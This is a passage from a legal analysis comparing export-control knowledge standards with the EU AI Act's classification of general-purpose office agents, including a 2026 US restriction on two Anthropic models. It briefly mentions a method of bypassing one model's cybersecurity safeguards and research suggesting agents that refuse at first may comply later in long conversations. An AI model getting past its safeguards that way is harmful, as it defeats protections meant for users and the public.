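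When a foreign user asks for such information, it is not obvious who has exported it. The article concludes that the developer is the best candidate if it also runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. But the developer does not choose the question, and it may not know the user's nationality or location, which determine whether a licence is needed. Exemptions for published information don't fully solve the problem, since a model can combine public facts into something no one has published.

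The developer cannot reliably classify each answer as the model generates it, and refusing everything that might be controlled would make the model useless for much legitimate engineering. Yet under American law a company can face civil liability for an unauthorised export even if a user tricked its model. An agent's provider is in a similar position under the AI Act, because its customers also decide after release what the product will do.

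### The Mythos letter

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an is-informed notice to restrict two AI models that were already in use. Anthropic had kept one of them, Claude Mythos 5, from wide release because of its hacking abilities. It had released the other, a related model called Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June with cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model.

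The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the Bureau to notify a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. The government did not publish the letter at the time, but Reuters obtained a copy. Its *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and quotes an expert as saying that the department had never used the emerging-technology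 power before.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It understood that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

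The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, announcing that exports and transfers no longer needed a licence (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5.

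It is doubtful that the law allowed the restriction. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and do not receive a copy. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress at the time would have given the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the Bureau had no such power. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Lutnick withdrew it a week later, leaving the legal question open.

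The breadth of the letter was also new. Section 744.22 covers a particular end use in particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person, whatever they wanted the model for. A Canadian paralegal summarising contracts needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. The department had used a rule about end use to control the models themselves. This may be justified when a product is dangerous enough and its provider can't tell its users apart, but the decision then depends on what the model can do, as it would under a control list, without the published technical thresholds that make a list predictable.

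Four Members of Congress raised this point in a letter to Lutnick, asking whether other public models had the same capability and what standard the department had applied (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He added that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. In 2000, Nilsson described the process for informing exporters as an interagency review. A lighter procedure makes sense for stopping a suspicious shipment that may leave tomorrow, but it is harder to defend for a decision that cut off all of a product's users.

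### An export and an agent's use

An exporter ships a pump on a particular day to a buyer named in the contract. If the sale needs a licence, an official considers the stated use before the pump leaves. The office agent in the earlier example has no comparable point at which an official would review its use. The company might subscribe in January, connect the HR mailbox in March and first use the agent on job applications in May, without signing anything new. An end-use statement from January would truthfully have listed summarising documents and left out job applications.

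The American rule on in-country transfers could handle some of these changes. It would suit reassignment fairly well, because a person, the HR officer, changes what the agent is for. It suits extension less well, since connecting a mailbox makes a new use possible without necessarily starting one. Drift has no real equivalent in the pump trade, because a pump does not start doing a different job on its own. The rules for pumps can therefore assume that a person chose each change of use.

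Catch-all controls also apply to only a few end uses, all of them grave. A pump maker can assume that nearly all its customers are harmless and concentrate on the few whose orders make no sense. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. By contrast, the AI Act's high-risk list includes recruitment, which almost every employer does. A supplier that looked for customers who might use its office agent in hiring would have to suspect most of them. It would also be unreasonable to make each customer wait for an official's decision, as a pump exporter must when the possible end use is a chemical weapon.

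A provider that hosts an agent can change or withdraw it at any time, whereas the pump maker loses control of the pump on delivery. Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in response to a letter that arrived on a Friday evening. But it could not, at short notice, disable them only for foreigners, even though nationality is much easier to establish than what someone is using a model to do.

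## What must a company know before a duty applies?

A duty that depends on use can bind a company only if someone there knows, or ought to know, what the use is. Export law has dealt with this problem for more than thirty years. A catch-all control applies to an ordinary pump only when the exporter has learned something about the buyer, and exporters and officials still disagree about how much the exporter must know. These standards are a good test for the office agent, even though they weren't written for hiring software, because they cover most of the positions a legislator could take, from requiring certainty to treating suspicion as enough.

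### From a notice to a suspicion

An is-informed notice leaves the least room for argument because it settles what the exporter knew. CSET explains that in the United States the notice can be oral, and officials need only say that a transaction could involve a prohibited use.

Without a notice, the American catch-all rules depend on "knowledge", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines in section 772.1 of its regulations. The definition covers a person who is sure of a fact, is almost sure that it will come about, or has "an awareness of a high probability" of it. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The same wording has been part of American anti-bribery law since 1988 and of the export rules since 1996, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. It targets wilful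 blindness, so a company that pays a middleman ten times the normal fee and never asks where the money goes can't defend itself by saying that nobody mentioned a bribe.

In the export rules, "reason to know" is just another name for knowledge as those rules define it. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition from the newer American rules on investment in sensitive foreign technology, makes it a separate category alongside actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. The distinction matters for a company that had all the relevant facts in its files but never put them together, because it arguably had reason to know even though it was not aware of anything.

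The EU's dual-use regulation uses the word "aware" where the American rules refer to knowledge, and lets member states decide whether "grounds for suspecting" a dangerous use are enough. For cyber-surveillance items such as spyware, Article 5 refers to an exporter that is aware "according to its due diligence findings". Due diligence means the checks a careful company makes on its product, its buyer and the likely use. Under the European Commission's non-binding 2024 guidelines on these items, "aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a mere possibility is not enough. But under the guidelines an exporter also cannot remain passive, and must have taken steps to learn enough to assess the risk.

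In the United States, a company that exports a listed item without the necessary licence commits a civil violation whatever it knew, a standard that Just Security describes as strict liability. Under the catch-all rules, however, the exporter's knowledge creates the need for a licence. If the pump maker never knew about the nerve agent, and nobody informed it, it did not need a licence. A law that held an agent's supplier strictly liable for every use its customers found would therefore go further than export law does for uses the exporter does not know about.

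The table applies each standard to the office agent, on the assumption that the duties for hiring software depended on knowledge.

| Standard | Where it applies now | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from an authority | EU and US export rules | A regulator writes to the supplier that a named customer is ranking applicants |
| Actual knowledge | EU and US export rules | The HR officer opens the ranking |
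| Awareness of a high probability | US export rules | A customer asks the supplier's help desk how to make the agent score CVs more consistently |
| Reason to know | US investment rules | The supplier's records show files named "CV" and "shortlist", but nobody connects them |
| Grounds for suspecting | EU export rules, where a member state opts for it | An administrator connects the HR mailbox |

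### What each company sees

The ranking may involve up to three companies. The model company runs the language model and receives the text of each request, which may include a CV, but it may not know which employer the request came from or what anyone did with the answer. The agent's supplier can usually see which accounts a customer has connected and which tools the agent has used. The employer knows what the mailbox is for and has the ranking. Sometimes one company fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does with Dots.

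An authority could send a notice to any of the companies involved, but it would first have to find out that software had ranked the job applicants. Intelligence services watch for people buying equipment for nerve agents, and customs officers can open crates, but no comparable body monitors HR mailboxes. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that software was involved has little reason to complain about it.

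The employer will mostly be the one with actual knowledge. The HR officer who reads the ranking knows about it, and BIS warns that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. But Export Law Blog, discussing charges against Amplifier Research, notes that the American rules do not settle when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. The HR officer is an easy case because reviewing applications is her job, but it is harder to say whether the firm knows what a technician glimpses on her laptop while repairing it.

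Suppose 1,000 customers connect an HR mailbox to an agent, and past experience suggests that 30% of them will end up using the agent to rank applicants. The supplier can be practically certain that some customers will do so, because even among 20 customers chosen at random, the chance that none does is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But the probability for any one customer is only 30%, which is hardly a "high probability".

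The American definition refers to knowledge of "a circumstance", and BIS's guidance refers to the facts of a transaction, so the supplier presumably has to know about the individual customer. On this reading, a supplier could know that its product ranks thousands of applicants a week and still have no duty towards any of them. If general knowledge were enough, the supplier would have duties for all 1,000 customers, including the 700 who never rank anyone. Such general knowledge is closer to what a company can reasonably foresee, which the AI Act treats separately.

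### Red flags

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance sets out a procedure for applying the definition of knowledge, based on red flags. These are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a buyer who declines installation although the price includes it, or who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that runs on 220 volts. An exporter that sees no red flags can generally take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate. If it does see one, it must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. It may go ahead if there is a good explanation; otherwise, it should abandon the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

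The guidance does not formally change the regulations, but ignoring it is risky because an exporter that ships despite an unexplained red flag may be found to have had "knowledge". BIS has also tried to add a firmer duty. An exporter that knows a foreign party has an owner on certain restricted lists would have to find out the size of the owner's share or get any licence that the owner's status requires. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones this duty until 10 January 2027.

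Red flags identify unusual customers, but recruiting staff is ordinary. A supplier that looked only for strange orders would see nothing unusual in an employer connecting its HR mailbox to an office agent, because the product is meant to handle mail. A useful red flag would have to describe what the agent does, such as opening forty CVs in a row and then writing a numbered list of names. The supplier could notice this only by observing its customers' work.

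Asking the customer is also less informative than in the pump trade, where the buyer knows the answer. If the supplier asks an employer whether it uses the agent for recruitment, the employer may honestly reply that the agent only answers letters, because nobody has noticed that it has drifted into ranking applicants. Asking works for reassignment, where a person chose the new use, but it can miss drift.

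### Knowledge after the sale

Most red flags concern a sale that has not yet gone through, but one covers later requests to service or upgrade an item. If a third party has altered the item for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence, the exporter must resolve the matter before doing the work. A supplier is in much the same position when a customer asks its help desk for more consistent CV scores, because it learns of the new use from the request for help.

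A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with later changes more directly. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips when the exporter has knowledge that they are destined for a data centre that will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to a significant volume of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the test is knowledge at the time of the transaction. But the control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres must investigate their customers and who owns those customers.

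In effect, the rule applies its knowledge test again when the use changes, and applies it to the party best placed to know. The same approach would make sense for an employer's office agent, but it would lack two advantages of the data-centre rule. That rule mainly concerns where a customer has its headquarters, which rarely changes from one day to the next. It also has a measurable threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. Hiring has no obvious equivalent, and a single ranking can lose someone a job. The rule does exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, and a data centre that relied on this exemption would need to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was.

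### A supplier that keeps no logs

BIS's guidance includes the instruction "Do not self-blind". A company must not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for instance by having its sales staff ask customers not to mention what a product is for. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. However, the instruction does not require a company without red flags to look for more information.

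A supplier that kept logs for two years, then switched them off the week after an engineer noticed CV rankings in them, has deliberately avoided learning how its agent is used. A supplier that has deleted the content of every task within an hour since launch, because its hospital and law firm customers insist on it, is not avoiding knowledge merely by deleting data. It may still learn how the agent is used from the accounts its customers have connected, from their complaints, and from anything an employee read before it was deleted.

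*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which tries to define corporate knowledge formally, draws a similar line. It measures a firm's knowledge by how readily the firm's systems can retrieve the information. A firm that passively fails to inquire is negligent, and one that fails to set up reasonable systems has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as if it knew. A firm is wilfully blind only if it is aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it, for example by not running an easy search or by keeping the relevant documents out of the company-wide search. In the paper's example, a drug company has data that all but establish a side effect but chooses not to confirm it, so it cannot claim ignorance if the drug later harms someone.

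By this reasoning, the supplier that never kept logs is not wilfully blind, though someone might accuse it of failing to set up a reasonable system. Its motive is hard to prove, since a sincere promise of privacy and a wish not to know can both lead a supplier to keep no logs. Contracts make this harder, because an employer that does not want its rankings noticed can demand that the supplier delete everything, and the supplier can then point to the contract. The supplier's use of its other data is better evidence than its stated reasons. If it studies how HR departments use the agent in order to sell them more subscriptions, it can hardly say that privacy prevented it from noticing what they use it for.

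### The agent's own notes

Suppose the office agent records in its working notes that it ranked 42 applicants and moved the top five to a folder for interviews, and nobody reads the notes. If a human assistant had done this, the American common law of agency would usually treat the employer as knowing about it. The law generally attributes to a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, facts that the agent knows and that matter to the agent's work, even if the agent never passes them on. Otherwise an employer could claim ignorance by hiring assistants who kept quiet.

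This doctrine does not clearly extend to software. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the common-law sense. It also mentions a possible compromise that treats agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law to more autonomous systems. An employer would then be most responsible for the notes of the agents it supervised least. This makes some sense, because an employer that leaves an agent to work alone has chosen to rely on it. But Kolt also cites Simon Chesterman's objection that agency stops being useful when an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

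Other scholars try to reach the same result without calling the software an agent. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind, because they infer intent from conduct and attribute people's knowledge to companies, which have no minds. This is true, but in those cases at least one person knew, and no one knows what is in the unread file.

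*Operational Agency* (2026) tries to close this gap by arguing that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks explicitly recorded in its system's logs. It relies partly on a 1987 American criminal case in which the court approved of adding together what different parts of a company knew, because companies compartmentalize knowledge. It also cites the "Pinto memos", internal cost-benefit analyses that a court accepted in 1981 as evidence that a car maker knew about the dangers of its fuel system. Both precedents are weaker support than they seem, because employees held the knowledge in each case, while a risk recorded in a system's logs may not be known to any employee.

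The American export definition suggests the opposite, because it infers awareness from the disregard of facts "known to a person", and no person knows what is in the file. The agent's notes are not addressed to anyone, and even information addressed to a company may not be enough to show knowledge. GW Thompson Law, a small law firm, discusses a case in which the authorities relied on an outside tip-off that the recipient may never have read, and doubts whether this shows that the exporter "knew" anything.

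However, if a firm counts as knowing whatever it can readily retrieve, the employer knows about the ranking, because it could ask the agent. This test is much harder to apply to a supplier that stores the notes of ten thousand customers. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts for break-ins missed one of the four cases, even though the company had strong reasons to search thoroughly.

The employer shouldn't be able to avoid the duty by leaving the file unopened for a year, but it would be harsh to say it knows about the ranking as soon as the agent saves the file. Unread notes are better treated as giving the employer "reason to know" than as actual knowledge. The case against the employer would be stronger if it had cause to open them, such as an applicant's complaint, and still didn't.

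### How strict the standard should be

Suppliers have a reason to monitor their customers under a strict standard, but benefit from learning as little as possible under a lenient one. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter standard, under which a company would count as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would conclude was "more likely than not", rather than highly probable. It also proposed a safe harbour, which would protect exporters from liability if they resolved their red flags and reported how. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

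BIS maintained that the new wording would change nothing, because careful companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. Industry disagreed, and the most common view in the 18 comments BIS received was that the revisions changed the substance of the definition. Several commenters predicted that few firms would use the safe harbour, and some thought it would be quicker to apply for a licence. BIS withdrew the whole proposal two years later (Federal Register, 2006). The companies had a point, at least about the wording, because a supplier that puts the chance of a ranking at 60% has passed "more likely than not", but it is doubtful whether it has reached "high probability".

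Cost is a better objection to a strict standard for agents than it was for exports. BIS could call the costs of its proposal minimal, and cite training courses priced at $75 to $350, because exporters would only have had to respond to information that came to them. Monitoring what thousands of agents do all day is a much larger task. BIS also expected the maker of specially ordered equipment to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. By that standard, the supplier of a general office agent would have less to investigate than the supplier of a specialized one, even though the general agent's use is harder to predict. The comparison is limited, however, because a supplier that hosts an agent can still observe it after delivery, unlike a distributor of goods.

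Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. To find out whether an agent is ranking applicants, a supplier might have to read their CVs. A law meant to protect applicants would then reduce their privacy by exposing their CVs to a company they had never heard of. The supplier could reduce the intrusion by looking only at which accounts and tools the agent uses, or by running an automatic check inside the employer's account. *Operational Agency* notes that many commercial AI systems already produce internal risk scores or flag suspect outputs. But if every flag counted as the supplier's knowledge, a supplier would face less legal risk without a detector than with one. Some form of safe harbour therefore makes more sense for agents than it did for exporters, but 45 days would be too long to wait for an answer about a ranking that took less than a minute.

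The remaining objection is that suppliers with duties based on mere suspicion might block HR mailboxes altogether, denying a harmless service to employers that only wanted their letters answered. Just Security, writing about models that can produce export-controlled information, rejects a standard of zero failures and recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for broad categories. Hiring would belong at the flexible end, since an undetected ranking of applicants does much less damage than an undetected nerve agent plant, and innocent uses of an HR mailbox are far more common. A supplier can also warn the customer that ranking applicants would trigger the hiring rules, rather than refuse the service or ignore its suspicion. An employer that has been warned will find it hard to say later that it did not know.

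## Does the EU AI Act treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk from the start?

The AI Act requires a provider to classify its system before selling it, when there may be no buyer yet, whereas an exporter of unlisted goods usually has no duty until it learns something about the buyer. For a general-purpose agent, the classification depends mostly on how the provider describes the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat an agent advertised for any kind of work as high-risk from the first day of sale unless its provider consistently rules out the high-risk uses.

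The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted it yet, so the May text could still change.

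### What the provider intends

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is determined by the provider's materials, not the customer's plans, and includes "the specific context and conditions of use". If the provider's brochure shows the office agent sorting CVs, hiring is part of its intended purpose, even if its engineers never thought about hiring. Hiring does not become part of that purpose just because an HR officer decides to use the agent for it.

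Under Article 3(13), what she does in that case is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A "misuse" in this sense can be quite sensible. A provider must consider foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment for a system that is already high-risk, but the possibility of misuse does not itself make a system high-risk under the Act. The European Commission accepts in its draft that a system "cannot be classified as high-risk" under the part of Article 6 that refers to the list if its intended purpose does not include a listed use.

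On this reading, a supplier could foresee that some customers will use the agent to rank applicants and still have no high-risk duties, as long as ranking is not part of the purpose the supplier has given it.

### The listed uses

An office agent is unlikely to be high-risk under Article 6 as a regulated product or safety component. That route applies only when an outside body has to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes this clearer by excluding software used solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

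An office agent would be classified as high-risk through Annex III, which lists 25 uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of these uses, so a hiring tool can be high-risk before anyone uses it. Under its supplier's original classification, an office agent may still not be high-risk even after it has ranked a thousand job applicants.

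The entries on employment cover recruitment software and also systems for deciding on promotion, dismissal and the terms of someone's work, for allocating tasks according to personal traits or behaviour, and for monitoring performance. A manager could easily ask an office agent which members of her team answer customers most slowly, or whether to refuse someone's request for leave. The European Commission gives refusing leave as an example of a decision that affects the terms of work. Allocating desks or fixing lunch breaks within a shift is too minor to count.

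Self-employed people are covered too, so even an agent that helps choose a plumber could be high-risk. According to the draft, software for comparing tenders is not high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating an offer from a sole trader, but it must not in effect select the person instead of the proposal. An office agent that compares three plumbers' prices would probably not be high-risk. If it also reads their customers' reviews and recommends the most reliable plumber, its classification is less clear.

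### Exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within a listed use but does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
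- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment simplifies registration but still requires it. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

The draft's examples help classify the tasks covered by the HR officer's instruction to "deal with the applications". Sending acknowledgements, scheduling interviews, and extracting information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search are exempt, while shortlisting, scoring and ranking are high-risk. For incomplete applications, the nearest examples come from visa processing, where a system that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them may be exempt, but one that filters out or hides documents is not. By analogy,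 the exemption may cover an agent that sends an incomplete application back, but not one that quietly discards it.

A system that profiles people is not exempt, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by suitability is almost always profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be, because it need not involve a judgement or prediction about them. The European Commission applies this limit strictly. For example, a tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters who made them.

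These exceptions suit specialised tools much better than general agents. The supplier of a program that only sends acknowledgements has one task to assess, whereas a general agent does whatever it is told to do next. Its supplier cannot truthfully claim that it performs only a narrow task unless something restricts it to that task.

### Linked systems and human review

A supplier might try to qualify for the exceptions by dividing the work among three components: one to read the mailbox, one to extract each applicant's qualifications, and one to rank the applicants. The first two look preparatory on their own. Under the draft, however, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The European Commission explicitly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

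Its example is a system for judges that extracts the facts of a claim, groups the claim with similar cases, searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and then suggests text for the ruling. Extracting the facts and grouping the claim would count as preparatory if the system did nothing else, but because it also suggests text for the ruling, the whole system is high-risk. A component can still qualify for an exemption if it is separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence the decision.

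This rule stops a supplier from disguising a hiring tool as a set of harmless parts. It covers linked actions only if they serve a high-risk purpose that someone intended, so it does not make hiring part of a general agent's purpose. It is also hard to apply when an employer connects agents from two suppliers and neither supplier had the combination in mind.

Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's intended purpose. It can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the system still produces the ranking even if the HR officer must approve it. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight took a system out of the high-risk category.

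### Products sold for everything

The definition of intended purpose works less well when a provider says only that its agent can do office work, or anything at all, than when it states a particular use. For such broadly described products, paragraph 12 of the draft says that the European Commission assesses the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

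A disclaimer "merely asserting" that the product excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the product's overall presentation, examples or market positioning provide for or promote those uses. Any limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. A company that presents its agents as designed to handle anything, as OpenAI does with Dots, would therefore need exclusions prominent enough to outweigh its advertising.

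Without this rule, suppliers could lighten their duties by describing their products vaguely, so every supplier would have a reason to say as little as possible about what its product was for. Because the supplier writes the description, it seems fair to interpret a gap in it against the supplier, much as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it.

The legal basis is weaker because paragraph 12 relies partly on foreseeability to bring a use inside the intended purpose, while a foreseeable misuse is by definition outside it. Legislators also included an explicit foreseeability test in the July amendment, which bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which producing them is a "reasonably foreseeable and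 reproducible outcome". The same amendment changed Article 6 without adding a similar test for the uses in Annex III, and a court might conclude that the legislators left it out on purpose.

The Commission could reply that paragraph 12 does not depend on foreseeability alone, because the provider must also have presented the product as broadly applicable. This is convincing for an agent advertised for any task, since "any task" ordinarily includes hiring, but less so for one advertised for everyday office work, where the provider may not have mentioned hiring only because nobody thought of it.

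### How paragraph 12 differs from a catch-all

Paragraph 12 resembles an export catch-all because it extends strict rules to unlisted products, but its default is the opposite. The pump maker may sell its unlisted pump until it learns of a dangerous end use or receives a notice, whereas the supplier of a broadly advertised agent has the high-risk duties until it rules out the high-risk uses. The supplier has these duties even if no customer uses the agent for hiring, and they cover the product for all customers, including those that only want summaries.

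The two rules also depend on different evidence. Under paragraph 12, the evidence is what the provider says about its product and what it could foresee, rather than what it has learned about a buyer. This makes the rule easier to enforce in one respect, because an official can read a website and a contract without investigating what any agent has done. It also gives the provider more control over the result. A provider that clearly excludes hiring in all its materials may stay outside the high-risk tier even if it suspects that many customers ignore the exclusion, whereas printing "not for chemical weapons" on the pump would not help a manufacturer that knew its buyer was making nerve agent.

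The supplier's knowledge may still matter indirectly. If its help desk tells a customer how to make the agent score CVs more consistently, that reply is arguably one of the "statements" that help define the product's purpose, and it contradicts the exclusion. The contradiction is much clearer if the supplier publishes the same advice as a help article.

Paragraph 12 is closer to a control list than to a catch-all in that it relies on what a product can do. However, a provider can keep its agent out of the high-risk tier by describing it differently, whereas an exporter cannot take a machine tool off the control list by promising that nobody will misuse it.

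### Three versions of the office agent

Suppose the high-risk duties have begun to apply, and three suppliers sell office agents built on the same model. The suppliers differ only in their terms, their advertising and the limits they place on the agent.

| Version | What the supplier says and does | Probable result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Silent terms | Advertises help with "any task, for every team" and never mentions high-risk uses | High-risk |
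| Bare disclaimer | Uses the same advertising, but a clause in the terms forbids use in recruitment | Probably high-risk |
| Disclaimer with technical limits | Names the excluded uses in all its materials, and the agent declines to evaluate applicants or staff | Probably not high-risk |

The silent version is the easiest to classify because its materials present it as broadly applicable and exclude no uses, and ranking job applicants is a feasible and foreseeable use. The agent could just as well assess a private customer's creditworthiness or mark an exam, so the supplier would need to prepare for several listed uses at once, although many of its customers will never use the agent for any of them.

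The bare disclaimer would clearly fail if the supplier's website showed an HR manager using the agent to review job applications. With the advertising in the table, the result is less certain. "Every team" includes HR, which suggests that the supplier is offering the agent for hiring despite the clause. The supplier could argue that a general slogan doesn't promote any particular use and that customers should read the terms, but this argument is weak because limits must be coherent across all materials. The clause also forbids only recruitment, so it doesn't cover a manager who asks the agent which of her staff are slowest.

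The third version has the best chance of staying outside the high-risk tier. Paragraph 12 does not expressly require technical limits, but in the draft's discussion of elections, the European Commission says that general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards fall outside the entry on influencing votes. Its example is a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that tells the HR officer it cannot evaluate candidates.

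The draft does not specify how well such a safeguard must work. An agent that refuses a request at first may comply later in a long conversation, as the tests by Bisconti and colleagues suggest. The standard in the ban on sexual images could serve as a model. Under that ban, the European Union regards safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

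Refusing requests would also not stop drift. Nobody asked for a ranking in the original example, so a limit triggered only by words such as "rank" and "score" would not have applied. The supplier would need to check the agent's output and, for instance, block any list that ranks named applicants by merit.

### Too many high-risk agents, or too few

Paragraph 12 could make nearly every general assistant high-risk, because suppliers market these products as able to do many kinds of tasks, and almost any capable agent can read a CV. This would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement in the draft that the high-risk category is limited and proportionate and spares most systems unnecessary burdens.

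A supplier can avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses, such as those in hiring, but a good exclusion is hard to write. "Not for any use listed in Annex III" is short and complete, but few office managers would know what it meant, and the draft asks for concrete limits. Explaining every relevant use in plain language would take a long notice. A supplier that also tried to block all these uses would probably block some harmless work, such as sorting job applications by date of arrival, because it resembles ranking them.

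Even if suppliers manage to write good exclusions, the rule could have little effect on what agents do. Suppliers would revise their terms and remove a few examples from their marketing, but the agent would work as before. The new terms would stop customers from using it to rank applicants only if those customers read and followed them.

The rule has some merit. The draft considers the supplier's examples and positioning as well as the contract, so a supplier that wants to avoid the duties cannot advertise to HR departments and loses some sales. Employers can also see from a clear exclusion that they are using the agent for something the supplier has not prepared it for. But a supplier with a well-known product might lose very little by never mentioning recruitment, since its customers will discover for themselves that the agent can read CVs.

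Easing one of these problems worsens the other. If acceptable exclusions are easier to write, fewer assistants become high-risk by accident, but the rule achieves less. Much therefore depends on how strictly regulators interpret "clearly, concretely, and coherently". Requiring technical limits wherever practicable would help with both problems, because a supplier could still keep its agent out of the high-risk tier, but only by making it less likely to do high-risk work. The Commission could add this requirement to the final version by extending its reasoning about elections to the other areas.

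Paragraph 12 also fits awkwardly with Article 25, which can make a company the provider if it changes the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. This implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk initially. The two are consistent if those are the systems whose suppliers have properly excluded high-risk uses. But the office agent, whose supplier did not exclude them, would already be high-risk when the employer bought it, so the employer would not change its classification by using it for hiring.

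### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products, but the European Union's July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A supplier that sells an office agent today therefore has no high-risk duties yet, however it advertises the agent.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. They matter because the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

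Some agents will have longer, because the Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date. Under the July amendment, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model by then can keep selling others without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An agent's grace period could end quickly, since suppliers often replace the underlying AI model, and doing so may well count as a significant change. Connecting a mailbox or giving the agent a new kind of task presumably would not count, because neither alters the supplier's design. An older agent could therefore start ranking applicants in 2028 without ending its supplier's grace period. However, according to the European Commission, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

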